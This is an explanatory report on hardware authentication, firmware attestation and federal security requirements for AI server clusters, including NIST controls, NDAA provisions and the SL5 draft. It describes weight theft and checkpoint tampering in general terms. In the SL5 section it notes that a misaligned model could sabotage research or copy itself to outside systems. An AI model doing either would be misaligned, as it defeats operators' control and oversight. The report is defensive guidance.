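# Hardware monitoring and authentication for AI servers in US federal data centres

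## What is inside an AI cluster and why ordinary server hardening misses part of it

An AI cluster is a group of servers that work as a single machine to train an AI model or to run a finished one for users (inference). The arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large cluster has thousands of them, along with network cards, switches and controllers. Most of these parts run their own firmware, which is software inside a device that runs below the operating system and remains when the operating system is reinstalled.

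Hardware authentication verifies that each device is the one the operator bought and that it runs the firmware its maker released. Hardware monitoring checks the devices for faults and tampering while they run. Most of the practices federal agencies already use to harden ordinary servers also apply to AI servers. But the usual tools monitor the operating system and the edges of the network, and much of an AI server's work is not visible from either.

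### One server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is an example of an AI server with eight accelerators. Its host, the ordinary part of the machine, has two Intel processors, 2 TB of memory and a Linux operating system. The host loads data, starts jobs and passes the arithmetic to the accelerators. Each accelerator has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which the manufacturer stacks and packages with the chip. NVIDIA puts the total at 2.3 TB. (NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* gives 2.1 TB for the same server, but eight times 288 GB is 2.3 TB.) While a job runs, this memory holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

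Two switch chips join the eight accelerators through NVLink, a proprietary link that carries up to 1,800 gigabytes per second for each accelerator. Traffic to other servers leaves through eight network cards, each connected directly to one accelerator and carrying 800 gigabits per second. The cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a card reads or writes another machine's memory without that machine's operating system handling the data.

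Two data processing units (DPUs) carry the storage and management traffic. A DPU is a network card with a computer on it. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes an operating mode in which the DPU's own processor cores control the card, and all network traffic to the host first passes through a virtual switch on those cores. This makes the DPU a good place for a firewall, but it also puts an intruder on the DPU between the host and its storage.

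The baseboard management controller (BMC) is another small computer on the server board. Administrators use it to power-cycle, reconfigure and update the machine remotely. It has its own network port, provides a remote keyboard and screen, and works independently of the host. For example, the DGX B300 will not boot with fewer than three of its twelve power supplies running, but its BMC still responds. Each DPU also has its own BMC. The server has eight self-encrypting drives for cached data and two boot drives that the operating system can encrypt in software.

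Nearly all of these parts have firmware. For the previous model, NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists about twenty separately versioned items, including the BMC, the BIOS that starts the host, the power supplies, the drives, the accelerators and the NVLink switches. The earlier *Version 25.02.6* also lists the network cards and the DPU. To find out whether an operator understands the hardware, an assessor can start by asking for an inventory this detailed, with a version for every item.

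### From one server to 8,192 accelerators

Take an imaginary federal cluster of 1,024 such servers, the example for every calculation from here on.

| Part | One server | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8 | 8,192 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2.3 TB | about 2,360 TB |
| Host processors | 2 | 2,048 |
| NVLink switch chips | 2 | 2,048 |
| Network cards for accelerator traffic | 8 | 8,192 |
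| DPUs | 2 | 2,048 |
| BMCs (one on the server board, one on each DPU) | 3 | 3,072 |
| Drives | 10 | 10,240 |
| Power supplies | 12 | 12,288 |
| Power draw | 14.5 kW | 14.8 MW |

Each server has 46 firmware images, counting one BIOS and one image for each accelerator, switch chip, network card, DPU, BMC, drive and power supply. The cluster has about 47,000.

At four servers to a rack, the cluster fills 256 racks. NVIDIA also sells a denser design, the GB300 NVL72, in which one liquid-cooled rack holds 72 accelerators in 18 trays and draws up to 142 kW. The example cluster would need 114 of these racks. In this design, the NVLink connections leave the server box and run through nine switch trays, and the switches have their own operating system. The newest generation, Vera Rubin (2026), doubles the speed of these links, and NVIDIA describes the whole rack as one accelerator. The main security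 change is that traffic that once stayed inside a single server now depends on switches that someone has to patch, authenticate and monitor.

Four networks connect the servers. The compute network carries traffic between accelerators, the storage network carries training data and saved models, and the in-band network serves users and job scheduling. The out-of-band network reaches every BMC, switch and power distribution unit, so it is the core of the management plane, which comprises the networks, controllers and software that administer the machines. In the reference design of NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, the in-band and out-of-band networks share physical Ethernet equipment, and only configuration separates them. However, *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes the out-of-band ports as belonging to devices that "should be physically isolated from users". An assessor should ask whether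 the operator separated the networks physically or only through configuration.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for civilian federal systems, has a more general description of a cluster's parts. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides scientific supercomputers into four zones. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a non-binding draft from July 2026 numbered SP 800-239, adapts the scheme to AI. The computing zone holds the servers, and the data storage zone holds training data and models. Users log in through the access zone, which also has a gateway for requests to the model. Administrators work from the management zone.

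Guo and Tomlinson find that AI clusters differ from supercomputers in having more accelerators per server and rack, more kinds of accelerator, heavy use of high-bandwidth memory, lower-precision numbers, and networks tuned for constant exchange between accelerators. Some of these differences affect security in ways that aren't obvious. Each new kind of accelerator adds another manufacturer's firmware to check. Model weights stored in an 8-bit format take up a quarter of the space of 32-bit weights, so a thief can copy them in a quarter of the time.

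### The basic terms

Checking 47,000 pieces of firmware by hand is hopeless, so the work rests on a handful of cryptographic ideas.

A **measurement** is a cryptographic hash of firmware, code or configuration that serves as a short fingerprint. Changing a single bit produces a different fingerprint. A measurement is of little use until someone compares it with a **reference value**, the fingerprint of a known-good version, which usually comes from the firmware's maker.

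The holder of a secret key computes a **digital signature** from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. Because this check covers only origin and alteration, a maker's signature on faulty firmware stays mathematically valid after the fault becomes public.

Every check depends on an earlier component having worked properly, so the chain must begin with a hardware component that the operator assumes works correctly. This component is called the **root of trust**. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that protects keys and supports checks on software before it runs.

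**Attestation** combines these. Suppose the operator wants to know what the third accelerator in server 417 is running. The accelerator signs a report of its identity and measurements, using a key that its root of trust protects. A separate machine checks the signature and compares the measurements with the reference values. If both checks pass, the operator has evidence about the accelerator without having to trust server 417's operating system.

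A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. **Confidential computing** is the processing of data inside an attested TEE. Disk encryption protects stored data, network encryption protects data in transit, and confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it.

### What ordinary hardening takes for granted

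To harden a conventional server, an agency patches the operating system, installs an endpoint agent, segments the network, inspects traffic between the segments and encrypts the disks. Each measure depends on an assumption about where the threat is.

Attackers can compromise firmware, which sits below the operating system, so patching the operating system is not enough and reinstalling it may not return the server to a clean state. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware integrity among the most significant threats to AI data centres, because firmware runs with high privileges and can outlast a reinstallation or even a new disk. Firmware is also slow to patch. NVIDIA's guide for the DGX B200 gives about 69 minutes to update the host side of one server from the previous release, with updates running in parallel, and 11 minutes for the accelerator side. A crew that updated the two sides in turn, one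 server at a time, would need eight weeks to finish the example cluster. Updating all the servers at once would use up about 10,800 accelerator-hours if they did no other work meanwhile.

An endpoint agent is a program on the host that looks for malicious files and behaviour. It is designed on the assumption that malicious code also runs on the host and that nothing at a lower level can tamper with the data the agent collects, but the BMC operates at that lower level. In 2023 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that endpoint agents, intrusion detection, anti-malware software and attestation by the host's TPM are all ineffective against a compromised BMC, as Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* reports. TPM attestation covers how the host started, so it is no evidence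 about the BMC, which is a separate computer on the same board. Agents also have no ordinary means of scanning an accelerator's memory or firmware, although they can monitor the host process that sends work to it.

Segmentation and inline inspection need a boundary that traffic has to cross, and little enough traffic crossing it for a firewall to inspect. Security engineers call traffic in and out of a data centre north-south and traffic between its servers east-west. During training, each accelerator repeatedly computes corrections to the model from its share of the data and combines them with those from the other accelerators. The traffic is therefore overwhelmingly east-west, and a delay on one link can hold up the whole job. In the example cluster, each server can send 6.4 terabits per second to other servers, eight times the capacity of its DPU connections, and the 1,024 servers together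 can send about 6,500 terabits per second. RDMA also makes this data bypass the host's operating system, where a software firewall would inspect it.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, compares widely used security standards with the design of training clusters and reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that the standards assume inspection and enforcement points which "simply don't exist in accelerator fabrics". Segmentation is still useful at the edges of a job, between tenants, and around the management plane. It can do little inside a job, because the accelerators have to exchange data freely to work.

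Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen drive. In an AI cluster, the weights also sit in accelerator memory, and long training runs save checkpoints, snapshots from which the job can restart after a failure. Any account with permission to read a checkpoint receives it decrypted. FAI points out that a checkpoint is both the recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards do not adequately cover its protection. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 2 TB and fits on one of the server's 3.84 TB cache drives. A full training checkpoint is larger, but a thief needs only the weights. At full speed, a single 400-gigabit link moves 2 TB in 40 seconds, and even the BMC's 1-gigabit port can do it in about four and a half hours.

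An attacker can also compromise a job by altering one of its checkpoints and waiting for the job to reload it. The wait may be short, because jobs reload checkpoints after hardware failures, which Guo and Tomlinson report occur daily and sometimes hourly in the largest AI data centres.

Ordinary incident response also assumes that defenders can disconnect a suspect machine, wipe it and carry on. But losing one server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks, and FAI lists the cost of lost computing time among the factors that complicate containment. Frequent failures also make detection harder. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip that passed its factory tests returns wrong results without any error message, which could look much like sabotage. To improve reliability, they recommend software that recomputes only the part of a training step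 that a fault destroyed. This also helps security, because an operator who can drop a server without losing much work will be quicker to isolate a suspicious one.

For attacks on firmware and accelerators, Guo and Tomlinson cite research, including NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, which reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware. The real incidents they name came through software, such as the malicious package that reached users of the PyTorch machine-learning library in December 2022, or through queries to a model. The case for hardware measures rests mainly on what an attacker could do and how hard the attack would be to detect.

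### What attackers want, and where they start

The most valuable target is the model's weights, since anyone who copies them gets the product of the training run. Attackers may also want to sabotage the model. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. An attacker may also want to deny service, by sending requests that take enormous computation or by attacking power and cooling. Some intruders want only a hidden presence in firmware that they can use later.

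What they can attempt depends on where they start.

| Position | Starting access | What ordinary hardening can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | The public gateway, login pages, any management port exposed by mistake | A BMC that answers from outside |
| Tenant | A legitimate account that runs its own code on the accelerators | Data left in accelerator memory; firmware changes by someone who rents a whole server |
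| Administrator | Privileged passwords for hosts or BMCs | Reading a job's data from the host; loading firmware below the level that host logs record |
| Supplier | The hardware or its firmware before delivery, and later updates | An implant that is present from the first start-up |
| Person in the room | The machines themselves | Swapped parts, probes on the board, stolen drives |

These positions overlap. A remote attacker who steals an administrator's password has the administrator's access, and Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders. It is hard for a buyer to do much about threats from the supplier's position. FAI observes that the small number of vendors weakens the buyer's bargaining power, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that AI data centres still depend on some components made in China.

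Neither of the two main analyses fully covers all five positions. Guo and Tomlinson list insiders and suppliers as threats but leave the building, the supply chain and personnel to a separate NIST effort. FAI studied only data centres where a single owner trains frontier models, so its study does not cover hostile tenants. A federal operator that shares a cluster between agencies needs to add hostile tenants to the analysis before applying FAI's findings.

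### What still applies unchanged

AI clusters still need conventional security. Administrators need multi-factor authentication and no more privilege than their work requires. Staff who leave must lose their accounts, and logs must go somewhere an intruder cannot edit them. The host needs patching because it feeds the accelerators, and without confidential computing, whoever controls the host can read what passes through it. Disk encryption protects the data on stolen drives.

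NIST's work on supercomputers gives a rough idea of how many existing security requirements need adapting for AI clusters. Each requirement in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security requirements, is called a control. A baseline is a standard set of controls, and an overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system. In its final overlay for high-performance computing, NIST (2026) started from the moderate baseline, tailored 60 controls and left the rest unchanged. FAI likewise calls many of the existing control families foundational and recommends an overlay rather than a new standard, though it would start from the stricter high-impact baseline.

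## Which federal requirements apply and which are voluntary

How SP 800-53 binds a federal cluster depends on who uses the cluster and for what, so the same 1,024 servers could fall under any of four sets of rules.

An operator must meet a requirement if a law, regulation or government directive imposes it, or if it is in a contract the operator has signed. An agency can also bind itself by writing a control into a system's security plan, because a senior official relies on that plan when deciding whether the system may run, and assessors test the system against it. Anything else is voluntary, even if its title includes the word "standard".

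### Finding the rules for a given cluster

Guo and Tomlinson note that NIST's standards apply to national security systems only if the officials who set policy for those systems expressly approve. Federal law (44 U.S.C. 3552) defines a national security system as one that holds classified information or whose function involves intelligence, cryptologic work for national security, command of military forces, or weapons. The definition also covers systems on which military or intelligence missions directly depend, but not routine ones such as payroll. Operators of national security systems follow Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSI 1253). It draws on the SP 800-53 catalogue, but the operator rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately and selects controls for each rating.

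The Defense Department uses CNSSI 1253 for its other systems too, through a process called the Risk Management Framework. A payroll cluster at the Pentagon therefore follows it without being a national security system. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War, which appears in some of the documents below.)

A civilian agency's remaining systems come under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2014. Two mandatory NIST standards, FIPS 199 and FIPS 200, require the agency to judge separately how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Limited harm is rated low impact, serious harm moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm high. The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline for the whole system.

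An agency that houses the cluster in its own building is also subject to Office of Management and Budget (OMB) policy on federal data centres. The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 required OMB to set minimum requirements for new facilities, including protection against power failure and physical intrusion. These requirements concern the building more than the servers. Congress made the provisions temporary, so the operator should confirm with OMB which of them still apply.

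If the agency rents the cluster from a commercial cloud provider, FISMA still governs the agency's use of it. The provider also needs authorisation through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which lets agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein says SP 800-53 became binding on contractors through FedRAMP and federal procurement rules. An authorisation covers only the services inside its boundary, so it may not cover an accelerator service the provider added later.

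| Use of the cluster | Binding starting point | What an assessor should ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency, own hardware | FISMA, an SP 800-53 baseline, OMB data-centre policy | The impact rating, security plan and signed authorisation |
| Civilian agency, commercial cloud | The agency's FISMA duties, plus FedRAMP for the provider | A FedRAMP boundary that names the accelerator service |
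| Defense Department | Risk Management Framework with CNSSI 1253 | Three separate impact ratings and the controls chosen for each |
| National security system, any agency | CNSSI 1253 | The same, plus the decision that the system meets the legal definition |

### The example cluster at moderate and at high impact

Suppose a civilian agency owns the example cluster and runs a model that helps staff search benefit claims. The agency decides that a leak, a wrong answer or an outage would do serious but not catastrophic harm. The system is therefore rated moderate on all three counts, and the moderate baseline applies.

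Now suppose the agency uses the same servers to direct emergency crews. The confidentiality rating might drop to low, but a corrupted answer could lead to deaths, so integrity would be rated high. That one high rating puts the whole system on the high baseline. If the agency ran both jobs inside one security boundary, the high baseline would cover all 8,192 accelerators, including those that only search benefit claims. Drawing two boundaries would avoid this, but the agency would have to show that they are effectively separated.

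The baselines are in a companion publication, SP 800-53B. The table shows which of the main hardware controls each baseline includes. A number in brackets marks a control enhancement, an addition that a baseline can include or leave out.

| Control | What it asks for | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA-3 | Identify and authenticate devices before they connect | Yes | Yes |
| IA-3(4) | Use attestation to do so | No | No |
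| SI-7 | Detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information | Yes | Yes |
| SI-7(1) | Run integrity checks at start-up, at set events or on a schedule | Yes | Yes |
| SI-7(2) | Alert staff automatically when a check fails | No | Yes |
| SI-7(5) | Respond automatically when a check fails | No | Yes |
| SI-7(6) | Use cryptography to detect changes | No | No |
| SI-7(7) | Feed detected changes into incident response | Yes | Yes |
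| SI-7(9) | Verify the boot process | No | No |
| SI-7(10) | Protect boot firmware | No | No |
| SI-7(15) | Authenticate software or firmware cryptographically before installing it | No | Yes |
| SR-9 and SR-9(1) | Run a tamper-protection programme throughout the system's life | No | Yes |
| SR-10 | Inspect components for tampering | Yes | Yes |
| SR-11, SR-11(1) and SR-11(2) | Keep out counterfeits, train staff to spot them, and control parts sent for repair | Yes | Yes |
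| SR-11(3) | Scan for counterfeits | No | No |
| SC-49 | Separate security domains with hardware | No | No |

Neither baseline selects any of the other SI-7 enhancements.

For accelerators, the most useful addition at high impact is probably SI-7(15), because it stops an administrator from installing firmware that fails a signature check. But neither baseline requires device attestation, a verified boot process or hardware-enforced separation, so an agency could meet every control in the high baseline without ever asking an accelerator for a signed report of what it is running. An agency that wants this evidence must add the missing controls to its security plan, which NIST's tailoring process allows.

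Even the selected controls have blanks for the agency to fill in. IA-3 applies to whichever devices the agency names, and SI-7 to whichever software and firmware it names. On an ordinary server, naming the operating system and the BIOS covers much of the important software and firmware. In the example cluster, an agency that named only the BIOS would cover 1,024 of 47,104 firmware images, about 2%, and might still pass its assessment. An assessor should therefore compare the exact wording in those blanks with the firmware inventory.

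### What NIST has published for this kind of machine

SP 800-234, the overlay for high-performance computing, is the closest to a finished federal document on these clusters. Guo, Licata and 15 colleagues (2026) published the final version in May 2026. They come from NIST, the Defense Department's supercomputing programme, NASA, national laboratories and universities, which means many of them work at places that run such machines. The overlay tailors 60 controls and adds guidance or discussion to each. The moderate baseline has 287 controls and enhancements, so the overlay adapts at most about a fifth of it.

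The legal force of the overlay, SP 800-234, depends on the agency. Under OMB's Circular A-130, civilian agencies must apply NIST's guidelines but have latitude in how they do it. Once an agency writes the overlay into a cluster's security plan, assessors can hold the cluster to it. The moderate version of the example cluster can adopt the overlay directly. The high version has to start from the high baseline and use the overlay's guidance where it fits, since adopting the overlay does not lower the baseline.

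SP 800-239, NIST's draft on AI data centres, recommends measures such as hardware roots of trust, confidential computing and human approval of critical actions, but it sets no mandatory controls. NIST published this initial public draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The text may change considerably, so anyone who cites it should first check NIST's publication page for a later version. The draft covers only the computing environment, so an agency also needs other rules for the building, the supply chain and staff.

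The law firm Wiley Rein expects agencies to put the draft guidance into procurement requirements once it is finished, as they did with earlier NIST publications. The firm, which advises companies that might have to comply, urged them to comment while the draft was still open.

### What Congress and the White House have added

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security in the Defense Department. The legal archive AGORA has copies of both.

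*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI. The policy must address model tampering, data leakage, model extraction, supply-chain attacks and several other threats. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems. The section does not mention firmware, accelerators or data centres.

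The second, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), deals more directly with hardware. The Secretary must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems that the department acquires, covering insider threats, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and continuous monitoring. The Secretary must then amend the defence procurement rules, or take similar action, so that contractors who develop, deploy, store or host these systems follow the framework. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that required for national security systems.

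(The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) puts counterfeit parts under section 1512. In the statute they are in section 1513.)

| Duty | Section | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and implement the AI cybersecurity policy | 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report on current practice to the two Armed Services Committees | 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
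| Develop the security framework | 1513 | None |
| Put the framework into contracts | 1513 | None |
| Update the congressional defence committees on progress | 1513 | 16 June 2026 |

All three dates have passed, but the department may not have met them. Congress asked the department to send the report and the update to congressional committees but did not require it to publish them. A contractor should ask its contracting officer for the dated policy and any contract clause that implements section 1513. Section 1513 obliges the Secretary to act, but it puts no direct duty on the contractor until such a clause exists.

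Section 1513 leaves unclear how much hardware the framework will cover. It applies to an AI system and "all associated components", but the examples it lists are source code, model weights, methods, data and evaluation software. A broad reading would include the accelerators and their firmware, and the references to counterfeit parts and physical security support that reading. The Secretary will have to settle the question in the framework.

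Another provision, section 6601, directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. The Congressional Research Service describes it as guidance, so it would bind an operator only if an agency adopted it or a contract included it.

In June 2026 the President signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Secretary of War 30 days, until 2 July, to prioritise the cyber defence of the systems they oversee, and gave CISA the same deadline to release directives and guidance for civilian agencies. The order sets no specific requirements for accelerators, firmware or data centres. Its scheme for giving the government early access to advanced models is voluntary for developers.

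Even so, a civilian operator has to check which directives CISA has issued since, because CISA's Binding Operational Directives are compulsory for civilian agencies. These directives can be quite specific about hardware. Directive 23-02 (2023) required agencies to take a management interface off the internet or put it behind strict access controls within 14 days of learning that it was reachable from the internet. It covered the remote-management interfaces of servers, which a BMC provides.

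The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 is not yet binding because it still has to become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026. Section 234 of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), provides for a pilot programme on tools that automatically check the security of the data in AI systems.

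Earlier versions went further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June summary proposed security standards for AI agents, a strategy for private data centres on military bases, and a single, modernised Risk Management Framework for all the services. A House subcommittee's May text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a plan to modernise top-secret networks and the AI computing on them. Negotiators can drop or rewrite such proposals, so operators should plan from the enacted text.

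### Who wrote the SL5 draft and the SL3 standard

The term Security Level 5 (SL5) comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a US research organisation. RAND proposed five levels of protection, each defined by the attacker it should withstand. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

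The SL5 Task Force, not RAND, wrote the draft SL5 standard. The task force is a non-profit group founded in March 2025, and it published version 0.1 a year later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is intended to help companies developing the most advanced models become able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves out many ordinary controls that SL5 would also need.

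Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They assume the attackers spend years on it, with up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. The main example of a target in their draft is a company close to automating its own AI research. They also recognise that a misaligned model could try to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems, but the draft does not yet include measures specific to those threats.

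The draft standard has no force in federal law. It is also not a substitute for federal authorisation, because it replaces government clearances with a private vetting scheme and lets the company's own security staff accredit a site. The security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency contributed to it, which suggests that the people who would have to apply it have at least discussed it. The draft includes a disclaimer that naming contributors does not imply their endorsement.

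RAND has separately worked on a standard for Level 3 (SL3). Jair Aguirre of RAND presented it at a NIST workshop on 22 July 2026, according to the workshop programme (NIST, 2026). On the same afternoon, Thiergart presented the SL5 overlay, and Bennett Tomlinson presented a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. Presenting a document at a NIST workshop does not make it a NIST standard, and it gives agencies no basis for recording SL3 or SL5 as a federal requirement.

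Sources disagree somewhat over how far off SL5 is. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends SL5 facilities for national security and emergency response, and argues that operators can build them today with proven technology. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial accelerators still fall short of their requirements. Both can be right, because RAND's design only runs finished models and sends data through one-way links, while the task force also has to protect training and research, where far more people and code need access.

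### A new standard or an overlay

Almost everyone involved wants security requirements written specifically for AI. They disagree about whether to put them in a new standard or add them to SP 800-53.

Supporters of a new standard can point to the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) confirms that NIST is developing them. FAI observes that existing standards fit training clusters poorly, so operators have to treat a cluster as an ordinary data centre or invent their own controls. Operators also lack shared terms for events such as the theft of weights or the manipulation of a checkpoint, which makes it hard to compare assessments. Some subjects have no existing control to adapt. For example, Thiergart and colleagues gave building construction its own section because SP 800-53 has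 no direct equivalent.

The argument for overlays is mostly practical. Thiergart and colleagues chose an overlay because high-security organisations already use SP 800-53, can adopt additions to it more easily, and can quickly see what is new. FAI also recommends overlays until a dedicated standard exists. In section 1513, Congress told the Secretary to draw on NIST's publications and extend the department's existing frameworks as far as feasible. SP 800-234 shows that an overlay can work for supercomputers, but it builds on the moderate baseline, so it is weaker evidence that an overlay would work for a cluster that a hostile state badly wants to enter.

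For a federal operator, an overlay is the better choice now because authorising officials already assess systems against SP 800-53, and there is no finished AI standard to use instead. But an overlay cannot add a feature the hardware lacks. If an accelerator cannot block the host from accessing its memory, the agency can only add protection elsewhere or accept the risk. A new standard would not solve this right away, though it might give the few manufacturers a single target to design for. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so buyers have to ask for them early.

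### Cost and speed

Stricter rules cost money and can slow work down. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to govern AI developers, based on expert interviews and a study of seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The paper predicts that mandatory government standards would provide the most security but impose the heaviest burden, while self-regulation would provide the least security and impose the lightest burden. An industry certification scheme would fall in between, probably with weaker rules to attract members.

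Their remaining option, authorisation for federal use, is the most relevant to agencies. It would extend FedRAMP to AI developers and apply only to those who want to sell to the government. Mitch and colleagues rate it medium on security, compliance and burden, and warn that very strict rules could drive developers away from federal work. They drew these judgements from other industries, and nobody has measured the effects on AI. They conclude that the choice of option should depend largely on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become.

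Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to weigh the same trade-off between reducing security risks and slowing AI development. For example, Thiergart and colleagues propose capping the rate at which data can leave the area that holds the model weights, but they acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible.

In the example cluster, a control that slowed every job by 1% would lose the equivalent of 82 accelerators. If the cluster sat idle for 30 days waiting for authorisation, the agency would lose about 5.9 million accelerator-hours, as much as it would lose to the 1% slowdown over eight years. An agency worried about lost computing time should therefore consider how long approval takes as well as what the controls require. Congress has begun to address approval times for cloud-hosted systems in the Defense Department. According to the Congressional Research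 Service, section 1521 of the 2026 act requires mandatory timelines for the officials who authorise those systems.

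## Buying accelerators and checking them on arrival

An agency has the most influence over an accelerator's security before it signs the contract. Nobody can add a root of trust to a finished chip, and a supplier that has been paid has little reason to publish reference values it never promised.

### What to write into the contract

Both the moderate and the high baseline include SA-4, the SP 800-53 control that requires agencies to put security requirements and acceptance criteria in their contracts. SA-4 lets each agency choose the requirements. For accelerators, Thiergart and colleagues ask for a root of trust with an identity built into the hardware, memory that the accelerator can block the host from accessing, encrypted links between accelerators, checks on code before it runs, attestation, and tamper protection.

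They wrote that list for defence against the most capable states. An agency buying for the example cluster could start with more modest terms.

| Contract term | What the supplier promises | What an assessor should ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware identity | A unique secret key in each accelerator, with a certificate from the manufacturer | 8,192 valid certificates |
| Signed firmware | Each device refuses firmware without a valid signature | The result of a rejection test |
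| Reference values | A signed, published measurement for every firmware release | A reference value for each version in the inventory |
| Vulnerability notice | A deadline for reporting flaws and supply-chain compromises | A named contact and the notices received so far |
| Update lifetime | Security updates until a stated date | An end-of-support date for every component |
| Right to test | The agency may test and open a sample before acceptance without losing the warranty | The test report and the signed acceptance |

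Two of these terms support controls already in both baselines. SR-8 requires agreements with suppliers about notification, but an agency could meet it by covering only supply-chain compromises, so the contract should mention vulnerabilities separately. SA-22 requires an agency to replace components that their maker no longer supports, or to arrange support some other way. An agency that plans to run the cluster for five years with only three years of updates would therefore have to do one or the other after the third year.

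### Barred suppliers and component inventories

Whatever assurances a supplier gives, section 889 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019 bars agencies from buying systems that rely on telecommunications equipment from Huawei or ZTE, or on certain equipment from Hytera, Hikvision or Dahua. From 23 December 2027, section 5949 of the 2023 act will also restrict purchases of electronics containing chips from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. CXMT makes memory and YMTC makes the flash chips used in drives, so the restriction could affect an AI server even if its accelerators come from another manufacturer. Specific products can also be subject to removal and exclusion orders through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, according to Inside Cybersecurity. The contracting officer should check for new orders before award and before each later delivery.

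An agency cannot apply these bans without knowing what is inside the server. It should ask for a hardware bill of materials, which lists each component with its maker, model, serial number and place of manufacture, and a software bill of materials, which lists the code inside each firmware image. Neither baseline requires the supplier to provide these bills. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161; Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the general federal guidance on supply-chain risk. Its current edition dates from November 2024 and, according to NIST, clarifies the advice on software bills of materials and vulnerability reports. It includes a questionnaire for assessing suppliers, which NIST has offered as a fillable form since December 2025.

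SP 800-161 includes a control that is not in the main catalogue, SR-13, which calls for an inventory of suppliers. For each direct supplier, the inventory records the contract, the products, the system that uses them and how critical they are. It doesn't cover a server maker's own suppliers, so the contract should require the server maker to pass the same security terms down to them.

The firmware inventory for the example cluster has 47,104 entries, but most should be duplicates. Servers with identical parts and firmware versions would have only ten different images among them, so any other image would need an explanation. There would be one each for the BIOS, accelerators, NVLink switches, network cards, DPUs and power supplies, and two each for the BMCs and drives.

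### Buying from a handful of vendors

An order for 8,192 accelerators is large for a civilian agency but small for a manufacturer that sells millions a year. Few companies make accelerators of this class, and moving software from one make to another takes work, so an agency's threat to buy elsewhere isn't very convincing. High demand weakens the agency's bargaining position further. Guo and Tomlinson write that this demand has shortened development cycles and left the supply chain "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured".

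Thiergart and colleagues point out that security features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the chip's maker sends the finished design to the factory. An agency that chooses an accelerator from a catalogue is therefore too late to change that generation, though several agencies asking for the same feature might influence a later one. At the workshop summarised in NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026), participants from industry, universities and government named procurement requirements, consortia and pilot programmes among the ways to give manufacturers an incentive.

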